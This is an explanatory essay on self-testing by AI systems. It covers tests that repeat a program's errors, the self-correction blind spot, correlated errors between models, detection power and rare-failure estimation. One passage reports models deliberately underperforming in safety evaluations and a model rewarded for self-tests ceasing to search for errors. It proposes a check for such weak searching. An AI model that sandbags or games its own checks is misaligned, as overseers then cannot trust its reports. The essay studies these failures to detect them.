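A failure on an input that meets the written conditions counts against the claim once the tester has checked the oracle and the other assumptions. The tester may narrow the conditions afterwards, but that produces a new claim. The original claim remains refuted, along with any high confidence in it. The new claim needs new tests because the tester designed it to fit the failures already found.

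The conditions should come from how someone will use the answer. A system that derived them from its own function could limit the claim to the years for which the function happens to be right. The claim would then have no counterexamples, but a person counting the days in a lease that runs past 2100 would still get the wrong total.

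## Errors shared by the tester and the tested

Suppose a language model has learned that every fourth year is a leap year. It writes a function that checks only for divisibility by 4, then writes a test for it. The test may even use 1900, since century years are an obvious case to try. But the model sets the expected result to true, the function returns true, and the test passes.

A model's test can repeat the error in its program for three reasons. The model may have the rule wrong. It may know the rule but copy the function's behavior because the function is in front of it. Or it may be able to spot the error in someone else's work but leave it uncorrected in its own. Questions about 1900 could tell these apart:

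| Cause | Asked whether 1900 was a leap year, in a fresh context | Shown the function as someone else's work | Asked to check the function it has just written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Answers "yes" | Misses the error | Misses the error |
| Influence of the answer in view | Answers "no" | Misses the error | Misses the error |
| Failure to correct its own output | Answers "no" | Finds the error | Misses the error |

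The causes can combine, but they need different remedies. A fresh context can't help a model that doesn't know the rule.

### Tests written after the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much a faulty program affects the tests a model writes for it. The researchers had five models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) write ten solutions to each task in three Python benchmarks. They kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong outputs, except those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task, they then chose the remaining solution that failed the fewest tests, so the faults were harder to catch than most.

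In one condition, each model wrote tests for a faulty program that appeared in the conversation as its own reply. In the other, it wrote tests in a new session from the task description alone. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without it. Every model did better without the code, with gains ranging from 7.9 percentage points (Llama 3.3) to 17.7 (GPT-4.1-mini).

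The new session removed both the faulty code and any sign that the model had written it. A further condition separated these two changes by showing the model the description and the faulty code together in a new session. Detection was 13.2 points lower than with the description alone, about as low as when the code appeared as the model's own reply, so seeing the code was enough to lower detection. The description made little difference once the model could see the code, since removing it lowered detection by only another 1.9 points.

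The expected outputs probably explain the difference. Tests written from the description alone didn't outnumber the others and ran about the same share of the code. They often triggered fewer faults, yet they detected more, so more of their expected outputs must have been right. Konstantinou and colleagues draw the same conclusion, though they didn't check the expected outputs directly.

The effect persisted when the researchers prompted the models to summarize the code first, reason step by step, or critique their own tests. With each of these prompts, the fault detection rate was 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone. On the MBPP problems, even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than the full description with the code.

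Without the code in view, the models still missed three quarters of the faults. Some of their tests never triggered the fault, and others probably reflected the same wrong belief or misreading of the task as the program. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but models tend to overlook similar cases. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14,320 tests by four models and found that the tests concentrated on normal inputs and left unusual values unchecked, even for simple functions. A model that overlooks an unusual input while writing a program may well overlook it again while writing the tests.

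### Correcting an error in one's own reply

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own output. The model gets a question with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In one version, the wrong answer is part of the user's message. In the other, Tsui inserts it at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot:

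$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but only 28% of the time when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models, none of them reasoning models, was 64.5%. For two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 52.5% and 41.4%.

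Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the answer, so it must have prompted the models to use knowledge they already had. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five collections used to train ordinary assistants, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

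Tsui's design can't show that the model recognizes its own work. An error in the model's reply differs from one in the user's message in position as well as apparent author, and a model may simply tend to continue a reply the way it began.

The blind spot also explains only a small part of the errors that models make on their own. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the rest may reflect wrong knowledge, which "Wait" can't fix. Every problem in the benchmark contained an error, so the improvement with "Wait" doesn't show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer. This is a real risk, since GPT-5.2 abandoned many right answers when asked "Are you sure?".

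### Reviewing the work in a separate session

If a model corrects errors more readily in other people's work, a self-test could show it the work in a new session without saying who wrote it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of work, made up of Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Song inserted five errors into each, and the model then reviewed them under four conditions:

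| What the reviewer saw | Reported errors that were real (precision) | Inserted errors found (recall) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The original request and the work, in a new session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The full conversation and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

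The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. Song first reported, based on the first of three runs, that a new session given only the finished work beat all three alternatives. Song later reanalyzed all three runs, excluding one set of same-session reviews whose records could not be verified. The new session still beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could be due to chance (p = 0.26).

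A second review in the same session seems to add mostly false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites another experiment by Song in which a second round of review increased false positives by 62%.

Whether the answer stayed in view may explain why Konstantinou and colleagues found a large benefit from a new session and Song did not. Song's new session removed the earlier conversation but still showed the answer, because a reviewer has to see the work. The new session that helped in the other study removed both. When Konstantinou and colleagues used a new session that showed the faulty code, they found no clear benefit, which supports this explanation, although the two studies also used different tasks.

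A self-test should therefore work out the expected answer in a session that contains the question but not the earlier answer. This is difficult with programs, because a tester often has to read a program to find an input that breaks it. The system can instead read the function and propose 1900 in one session, then work out the right result in another session that contains only the task description and the year. Hamidi and colleagues found that rewriting expected outputs in a similar way helped their models only a little, and they conclude that people still need to check those outputs.

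Each remedy can help with some causes and not others:

| Remedy | Wrong knowledge | Answer in view | Failure to correct its own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Wait" after the answer | No | No | Yes |
| Review the answer in a new session | No | No | Yes |
| Work out the answer again in a new session that hides the first one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Look up the answer in an independent source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

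### Asking a different model

When no independent source is available, a system can check its prediction against a different model, which may have information the first one lacks. The more often the two models make the same errors, the less this helps.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

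| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and design.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of the models' probabilities and overall accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

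$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own output probabilities, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose each question has four options and each model gives the right one an average probability of 80%. Two independent models would both pick the right option with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the same wrong option with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.013, so c_exp is about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.80, the similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

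Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

Both studies also found that shared errors distort a model's judgment of other models. If the judge and the tested model give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as right. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%.

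These measures may overstate how much models share real misconceptions. Some wrong options tempt almost any reader, so two models can agree more often than random guessing would predict without sharing a misconception. The 2026 paper *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses a fairer baseline, comparing two models' agreement with how often other models share a wrong answer to the same question. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the trend with accuracy, because two accurate models may both give the right answer where the key is wrong and appear to share an error.

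More recent results suggest that newer models still share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on the same 16 of 480 questions from largely solved benchmarks, and on the same 6 of 200 harder ones. No vote among these models could have answered those questions correctly. The shared failures made up about 3% of each set, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, and the excess remained when the group had only one model from each company.

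*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one well-informed forecaster will usually surprise another.

A different model can still expose many errors. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong and a second model gets 50 of those wrong too. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, as on Helm, the second model repeats 30 of the first model's errors and disagrees on the other 70. Each disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, so the question is worth sending to an oracle. If the second model's wrong answers were random, it would repeat only about 17 of the errors.

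Shared errors matter most when the second model decides which answer is right. They do less harm when it searches for counterexamples that a program can verify, because one verified counterexample is enough to refute a prediction. In PBT-Bench, eight models together found nearly all the planted bugs, because only one model had to find each bug.

### Twenty-six ways to reuse a small model's programs

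A system could also generate several programs and use tests to choose or repair one. In the study of 26 such methods mentioned earlier, İşcan tested whether this helps three coding models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each task, a model wrote eight programs, and the baseline returned the first that passed the visible tests. İşcan then used separate, hidden tests to check whether the returned program was correct.

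Some of the 26 methods chose the program whose behavior was most typical of the group. Others trained a classifier to predict which programs were correct, eliminated programs that failed extra checks, or showed the model a counterexample and asked it to repair the program. Any method that generated more programs had to stay within the same budget as the baseline. None of the 26 methods reliably improved accuracy. İşcan gives three reasons.

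On 30 hard tasks, İşcan let the model write 16 programs instead of eight. It still produced no correct program on 16 of the tasks, so no method of choosing among the programs could succeed on those. The errors were systematic, and more attempts mostly repeated them.

**The wrong programs that passed the visible tests looked like correct ones.** Among 255 programs that passed the visible tests, one classifier predicted which would pass the hidden tests no better than chance. The same features predicted almost perfectly which programs would pass the visible tests. A different signal, based on how programs behaved on automatically generated inputs, identified many of the hidden failures. But it didn't improve the final choice, because the programs it favored already agreed with the one the system would have returned.

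**The majority was rarely wrong when a correct program was available.** İşcan argues, under a simplifying assumption, that choosing among programs can give a net gain only when most of those that pass the visible tests are wrong and at least one is correct. This never occurred in 26 tasks designed to produce it. On two larger benchmarks there was some room for improvement. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, a perfect choice would have solved 6 to 17 more tasks than the baseline, but choosing by majority behavior solved at most 3 more.

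İşcan also tried metamorphic tests, which check relations between a program's outputs. A relation is sound if every correct program satisfies it. For example, sorting an already sorted list should leave it unchanged. İşcan estimates that about 83% of the model's real bugs violate no sound relation, based on 10 of 12 faulty programs in one purpose-built benchmark. With so few programs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all. İşcan tried only a fixed set of relations, and a relation written for a particular program might expose more bugs.

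One change outside the 26 methods did improve measured accuracy. The software that extracted programs from the model's replies had discarded some correct ones, for instance because the function was named "Add" when the tests called "add". Fixing this raised the number of tasks that DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B was credited with solving from 29 to 41 out of 164 on one benchmark, and from 128 to 161 out of 370 on another. The model had already solved these additional tasks, so their reported failures were false alarms.

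These results apply only partly to larger models. Any model will have tasks on which all its attempts fail for the same reason, though for a stronger model those tasks are harder. But stronger models can build tests that reveal errors small models can't detect. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, found errors in most of the harder programs in UOJ-Bench, all of which had passed the standard tests. A system can also bring in new evidence, as the 27-billion-parameter agent did with BLACKSWAN.

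The visible tests also made İşcan's baseline unusually strong. On the two larger benchmarks, they were the full original test suites, while someone who asks a model for a function may provide no tests. More wrong programs would then get through, so a self-test would have more errors to find. İşcan expects that weaker visible tests could change the result, and notes that several of the 26 verdicts are based on too few tasks to guarantee that a method does no harm.

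### When a system benefits from a weak search

Training may also reward a system for not finding its errors. Suppose a company uses a model's answers without human review whenever a self-test finds no counterexample, and rewards the model during training for each answer the company uses. The model can increase its reward by giving better answers or by choosing easier tests.

A model can stop searching carefully for errors without any intention to deceive. Deng and colleagues at first rewarded a model only for correct verdicts. Because most of the correct verdicts were "faulty", the model could usually earn the reward by giving that answer without a careful search, and it almost stopped running code.

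A model might also deliberately put less effort into finding counterexamples. In safety evaluations from 2025 and 2026, some models deliberately did worse on a test when the scenario gave them a reason to, such as a warning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Most of these scenarios were artificial, and the models were lowering their own scores instead of hiding errors in their work. The results are evidence that some models can withhold effort, but they don't show how often a model would do so when testing its own predictions.

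When a self-test finds no counterexample, the program may be correct or the search may have been weak, and the result doesn't show which. One way to test for weak searching is to give the system programs with known faults and change only what it is told will happen if it finds one. The programs' apparent author should stay the same, because a lower detection rate on programs the system is told are its own could come from the self-correction blind spot. If the system finds fewer faults when a fault would delay its own release, the incentive is the likely cause. This check works only if the system can't distinguish the experiment from ordinary use, because otherwise it could search thoroughly in the experiment and weakly elsewhere.

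## What finding, or not finding, a counterexample shows

The year 1900 refutes the leap-year function, because the claim was that the function is right for every year. Yet someone who uses it only for dates from 1901 to 2099 will never see it fail. The result of a search can bear on three separate conclusions, each of which rests on different evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence for it | Leap-year function |
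|---|---|---|
| The universal claim is false | One verified counterexample | False, because of 1900 |
| Failures are frequent in use | How often people use inputs on which it fails | 3 years in 400 over a full cycle, none from 1901 to 2099 |
| Confidence should change | How likely the result was if the prediction is right, and if it is wrong | Confidence that the function is correct falls from 97% to zero |

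*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction about harmful replies from language models. Finding an input that produces a harmful reply doesn't establish how often such replies occur.

### How far a search should move confidence

Let e be the probability that a prediction is wrong before the search. Detection power d is the probability that the search finds a counterexample if the prediction is wrong, and f is the probability of a false alarm if it is right. A search can report nothing for two reasons. It missed an error, which has probability e(1 − d), or it correctly passed a right prediction, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − f). Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two:

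$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{no counterexample}) = \frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

The same reasoning applies when the search does report a counterexample:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{counterexample reported}) = \frac{ed}{ed + (1-e)f}$$

Suppose a calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence, so 50 are wrong. Suppose also that a reliable script checks every counterexample, so there are no false alarms. The table uses three detection powers from earlier experiments. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written by models detected 14% of the faults when the models could see the faulty program and 25% when they could not. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, models recognized and exposed 50% of faulty programs on average.

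| Detection power | Errors found | Errors missed | Predictions that survive | Chance that a survivor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7 | 43 | 993 | 4.3% |
| 25% | 12.5 | 37.5 | 987.5 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 975 | 2.6% |

Surviving a weak search is almost no evidence that a prediction is correct. Detection power in the study by Bansal and colleagues ranged from 13% to 75%, depending on the model. If a prediction had a 5% chance of being wrong, surviving a search by the weakest model would lower that chance to 4.4%, and surviving one by the strongest would lower it to 1.3%.

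False alarms weaken the evidence from finding a counterexample more than the evidence from not finding one. With 50% power and a 10% false-alarm rate, the search reports counterexamples to 25 of the 50 wrong predictions and 95 of the 950 right ones. Only 25 of the 120 reports are true, so a report raises the chance that a prediction is wrong from 5% to just 21%. If the system changed its answer after every report, about four in five of the answers it changed would have been right. If a second, independent oracle accepts all the true counterexamples and rejects 90% of the false ones, 25 true and 9.5 false reports remain, and the chance of error rises to 72%.

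The starting value of 5% is too low when a system tests the predictions it finds most suspicious, because more of them are wrong than its stated confidence implies. If half of them are wrong, a prediction that survives a search with 50% power and no false alarms still has a 33% chance of being wrong.

### Repeating a weak search

If searches are independent, k of them together have a detection power of

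$$d_k = 1 - (1-d)^k$$

If each search has a 14% chance of finding an error when one exists, ten independent searches have a 78% chance of finding it. A prediction that had a 5% chance of being wrong before the searches has a 1.2% chance if all ten find nothing. These figures assume that a search is no less likely to find an error because earlier searches missed it. That is rarely true, since some errors are harder to find than others, and a model may be unable to find some of them at all.

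Suppose a model can never find 60% of its errors, because they come from rules it has wrong, and has a 35% chance of finding each of the others in any one search. A single search then has a power of 0.40 × 0.35 = 14%, the same as before, but repetition helps much less:

| Searches | Power if independent | Power if 60% of errors are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 78% | 39% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 40% |

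If s is the share of errors that the tester never sees and g is the chance of finding one of the rest in a single search, then

$$d_k = (1-s)\bigl[1 - (1-g)^k\bigr]$$

which approaches 1 − s as k grows but never exceeds it. In this example, the chance that a surviving prediction is wrong never falls below 3.1%, however long the search continues. Passing that limit takes a different tester or new evidence.

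Repeating the search also makes false alarms more likely. If each search has a 10% chance of flagging a correct prediction, ten independent searches have a 65% chance of flagging it at least once. Even if each search had a 50% chance of flagging a wrong prediction, a flag from at least one of the ten would raise the chance of error only from 5% to 7.5%.

### Severe tests

In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of evidence, as İşcan summarizes it, a claim gains support only to the extent that it has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. When a search finds no counterexample, its severity as a test of the prediction is its detection power, the probability that it would have found a counterexample if the prediction were false.

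How severe a test is depends on the error it is meant to find. Checking a leap-year function on 2023 is a severe test for the fault of returning true for every year, because a function with that fault would certainly fail. The same check can't detect a fault in how the function handles century years, because 2023 isn't one. Likewise, a search with an average power of 50% might be almost certain to find arithmetic slips but very unlikely to find a misread instruction, and a tester who reports only the average hides that difference.

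Unlike the Bayesian calculation, Mayo's approach assigns no probability to the claim itself. Severity describes the test, so nobody has to defend the 5% starting value. But someone deciding whether to use 1,000 surviving answers without review wants to know how many are wrong, and severity alone can't supply that number. Estimating it requires both the power of the search and an estimate of how often the system was wrong before the search.

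### What a run of clean random tests supports

A tester who wants to know how often a system fails can draw inputs at random from those people will use. Let r be the unknown failure rate. The probability that n independent draws include no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r were greater than some limit α, this probability would be less than (1 − α)ⁿ. To claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most α, the tester therefore needs

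$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a limit of 5% and 90% confidence, ln 0.10 / ln 0.95 = 44.9, so the tester needs 45 clean tests. İşcan derived this bound to show that a benchmark of 32 tasks or fewer is too small to establish that a method does harm in at most 5% of cases, even if the method does no harm on any of the tasks. The 90% confidence means that if the true rate were above 5%, fewer than 10% of 45-test runs would be clean. The probability that this particular system's rate is below 5% is a different quantity, and calculating it would again require a starting value.

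The number of tests grows in inverse proportion to the limit:

| Failure rate to rule out, at 90% confidence | Clean random tests |
|---|---|
| Above 5% | 45 |
| Above 1% | 230 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,302 |
| Above 0.001% | about 230,000 |

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, summarize the problem as "zero is not a rate". They cite a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. If those runs were a random sample of use, they would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.08% at 90% confidence. A rate just under that limit would still produce about 800 failures in a million uses.

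A universal claim can also be false when the failure rate is low. The leap-year function fails on three years in a 400-year cycle, a rate of 0.75%, so 45 years drawn independently at random have only a 29% chance of including at least one failure. If the function passes on all 45, the tester may correctly claim that its failure rate is at most 5%, but not that the function is correct. The tester would need to draw 306 years to have a 90% chance of exposing the error.

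### Correcting for where the search looked

The bound fails for a searched sample because the tester didn't draw the inputs at random from ordinary use. The failure rate in such a sample can be far too high or far too low. In the cycle from 2001 to 2400, a tester who checks only the four century years sees the leap-year function fail on three of them, a rate of 75%. A tester who checks 45 odd-numbered years sees no failures, and would see none in any number of odd years. (The discovery ratio, which compares errors found with errors expected, has the same weakness.)

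Importance weighting can repair the estimate if the tester knows how likely the search was to pick each input. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the search. The tester draws N inputs from Q, records f(x) = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and computes

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

If the search picks an input ten times as often as it comes up in ordinary use, a failure on that input counts for a tenth as much. Suppose the tester spends half of the draws on the four century years and half on the other 396. Each century year has a probability of 1/400 in ordinary use and 1/8 in the search, so its weight is (1/400)/(1/8) = 0.02. If 38 of 100 draws fail, all on century years, the estimated failure rate is 38 × 0.02 / 100 = 0.76%, close to the true 0.75%. The standard error is about 0.1 percentage points,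 and matching that with uniform sampling would take about 7,900 draws.

The estimate is right on average only if the search has some chance of picking every input that fails in use. If this search could never pick 2300, the estimate would average 0.5%, and you couldn't tell from the results that this was too low. A very small chance also causes problems. As Yang and colleagues explain, if an input is much rarer in the search than in use, most runs miss it and come out too low, while the few that include it give it an enormous weight and come out far too high. A common safeguard is to mix some ordinary draws from P into the search. If they make up a tenth of all draws, no weight can exceed 10.

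Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied the method to school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, using about 100,000 versions of each. They counted a case as a failure if the majority vote over several answers was wrong. Failures were rare but highly concentrated. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. To find failures, they started with uniform draws, noted which values appeared in failures, drew those values more often, and repeated. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision.

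The estimates also distinguished between two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time on the same problem. GPT-OSS-20B failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061%. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to estimate, so the results don't show how well the search works when failures are rarest.

When a language model chooses a test case such as the year 1900 by reasoning, nobody knows how likely it was to propose each of the other years, so the results can't be weighted. This kind of self-test can refute a claim but can't estimate a failure rate. The simplest remedy is to test a separate random sample too and apply the bound only to that sample.

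### Adding up evidence one test at a time

An agent that plans each test after seeing the last result can also "confirm" a false hypothesis by testing it until one result passes by chance. If it stops at the first result that would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, it has a 65% chance of confirming the hypothesis within ten independent tests.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein in the immune system). The null hypothesis is that the gene does not regulate it. One language-model agent proposes something that should hold if the null is true, for example that the gene's activity is unrelated to that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. Another agent tests this on existing data and returns a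 p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null is true.

POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null is true:

$$e_i = \kappa\, p_i^{\kappa - 1}, \quad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

The average is 1 because a valid p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the null, and the integral of κp^(κ−1) over that range is 1. One can think of the e-value as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, the bet is at best fair, and reinvesting the winnings in further fair bets gives no expected profit. The running product E of the e-values therefore also averages at most 1, and Markov's inequality gives

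$$P\!\left(E \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[E] \le \alpha$$

The guarantee holds even if the agent decides after each result whether to continue. For an error rate of 10%, the system rejects the null once the product reaches 10. In the ZAP70 example, κ is 0.5:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between the proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
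| Activity of the genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Variants that affect the gene's activity | none | none given | none given |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The last product is half of 2.67 × 23.1, which would make sense if the system assigned the third test a p-value of 1. Both figures are well above 10, so POPPER rejects the null hypothesis.

POPPER's name can mislead, because the system tries to falsify the null hypothesis, not the original one. If it rejects the null, it counts the original hypothesis as validated. If it doesn't, the original hypothesis may be false or the tests may have been weak, as with any search that finds nothing.

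The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The main null hypothesis must imply each null hypothesis the agent tests, each p-value must be valid given what the agent has already seen, and the decision to stop must depend only on past results. POPPER shows the design agent only the names of the rows and columns, so it can't pick a test because the data look promising. A separate model discards tests irrelevant to the hypothesis.

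Huang and colleagues measured the error rate on data whose columns they had shuffled, which destroys any real relationship, and power on hypotheses with published support. With the limit at 10%, the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

| Hypotheses | False validations | Power | False validations without the relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench (six fields) | 10.3% | 63.8% | 13.4% |
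| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 30.0% |

The 10.3% is slightly over the limit but well within the variation between runs. Removing the relevance check more than tripled the error rate on the gene hypotheses, because a test that doesn't follow from the null can fail even when the null is true. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, false validations on the interleukin-2 set reached 78%. The mathematical guarantee on the error rate holds only if the model follows the assumptions, which a weak model doesn't. In a small comparison on this set, nine biologists who had or were pursuing doctorates had error rates and power similar to POPPER's. POPPER was 9.7 times faster.

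Most validated hypotheses can be false even when the error rate is controlled. For example, if one in ten of the interleukin-2 hypotheses were true, POPPER's figures would imply that 44% of those it validated were true.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Tests that find no failures give only an upper limit on the failure rate, and for very rare failures even that takes more tests than anyone can run. Since 2024, researchers have developed ways to estimate such rates from far fewer runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches on small models. One searched for inputs that produce the rare output and applied importance weights. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated. The search did better, and both beat random sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with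 Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, such a search often finds no input that produces them, so it estimates their probability as zero. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't depend on finding a failing input, because there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

A language model can also fail occasionally on an input it usually handles correctly, because it picks its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Another model judged the answers, and false alarms also add up over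 that many answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if every answer were safe.

To avoid such large samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang and colleagues instead adjusted the model's weights to make the rare output more common. They tested their method on events as rare as one in a billion, but only with models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) left the model unaltered and devoted more of the sampling budget to partial answers that seemed likely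 to lead to a failure.

Another approach measures failures where they are common and extrapolates to where they are rare. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, did this by blending Qwen3 4B with a less safe version of itself. Reichherzer and colleagues used the difference between a model before and after safety training. If p_M gives the next-word probabilities before training and p_N those after it, the blended model is

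$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_M + \alpha\,(\log p_M - \log p_N) - \log Z_\alpha$$

where Z_α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 the original, while positive values reverse the training and go further. In their main example, the trained model should compare secret passwords in a way that takes the same time for any input, and it fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. Two thousand runs typically showed no failures. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. Those failures also reveal how fast the failure rate changes with α, because the researchers can calculate how the probability of each failing answer would change. They then follow that slope back to α = −1.

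Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The extrapolation assumes that the slope stays about the same, and the method requires access to both versions of the model.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst case over many different requests. They measure the probability p that each request draws out a harmful answer, convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

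$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. Suppose one request in 100 has a p above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p above 1%. Continuing the line, one in 10,000 should have a p above 4.6%, and one in 100,000 above 13%. A developer could thus foresee a dangerous request without having seen one.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Most of these forecasts used the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of getting any useful instructions.

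The forecast fails when the tests lack a rare kind of request that appears in use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million and makes a model comply when it should refuse. A million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They point out that if scores on common inputs reveal little about scores on rare ones, no forecast from common inputs can succeed. They therefore trained models to make their worst failures more predictable, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main settings. Like a longer search, a better curve cannot account for a kind of error that never appears in the evidence.

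All of these methods also need someone to define the failure in advance and an oracle to recognize it. They can estimate how often a model writes an insecure comparison, but not how often it makes mistakes that nobody has thought to define.

### Reporting a self-test

"The system found no counterexample" says little without the details that determine detection power. A useful report on a corrected leap-year function might contain the following (the numbers are invented):

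| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | All years from 1583 to 9999, by the Gregorian calendar |
| Budget | One search of 20 chosen years, and 45 years drawn at random |
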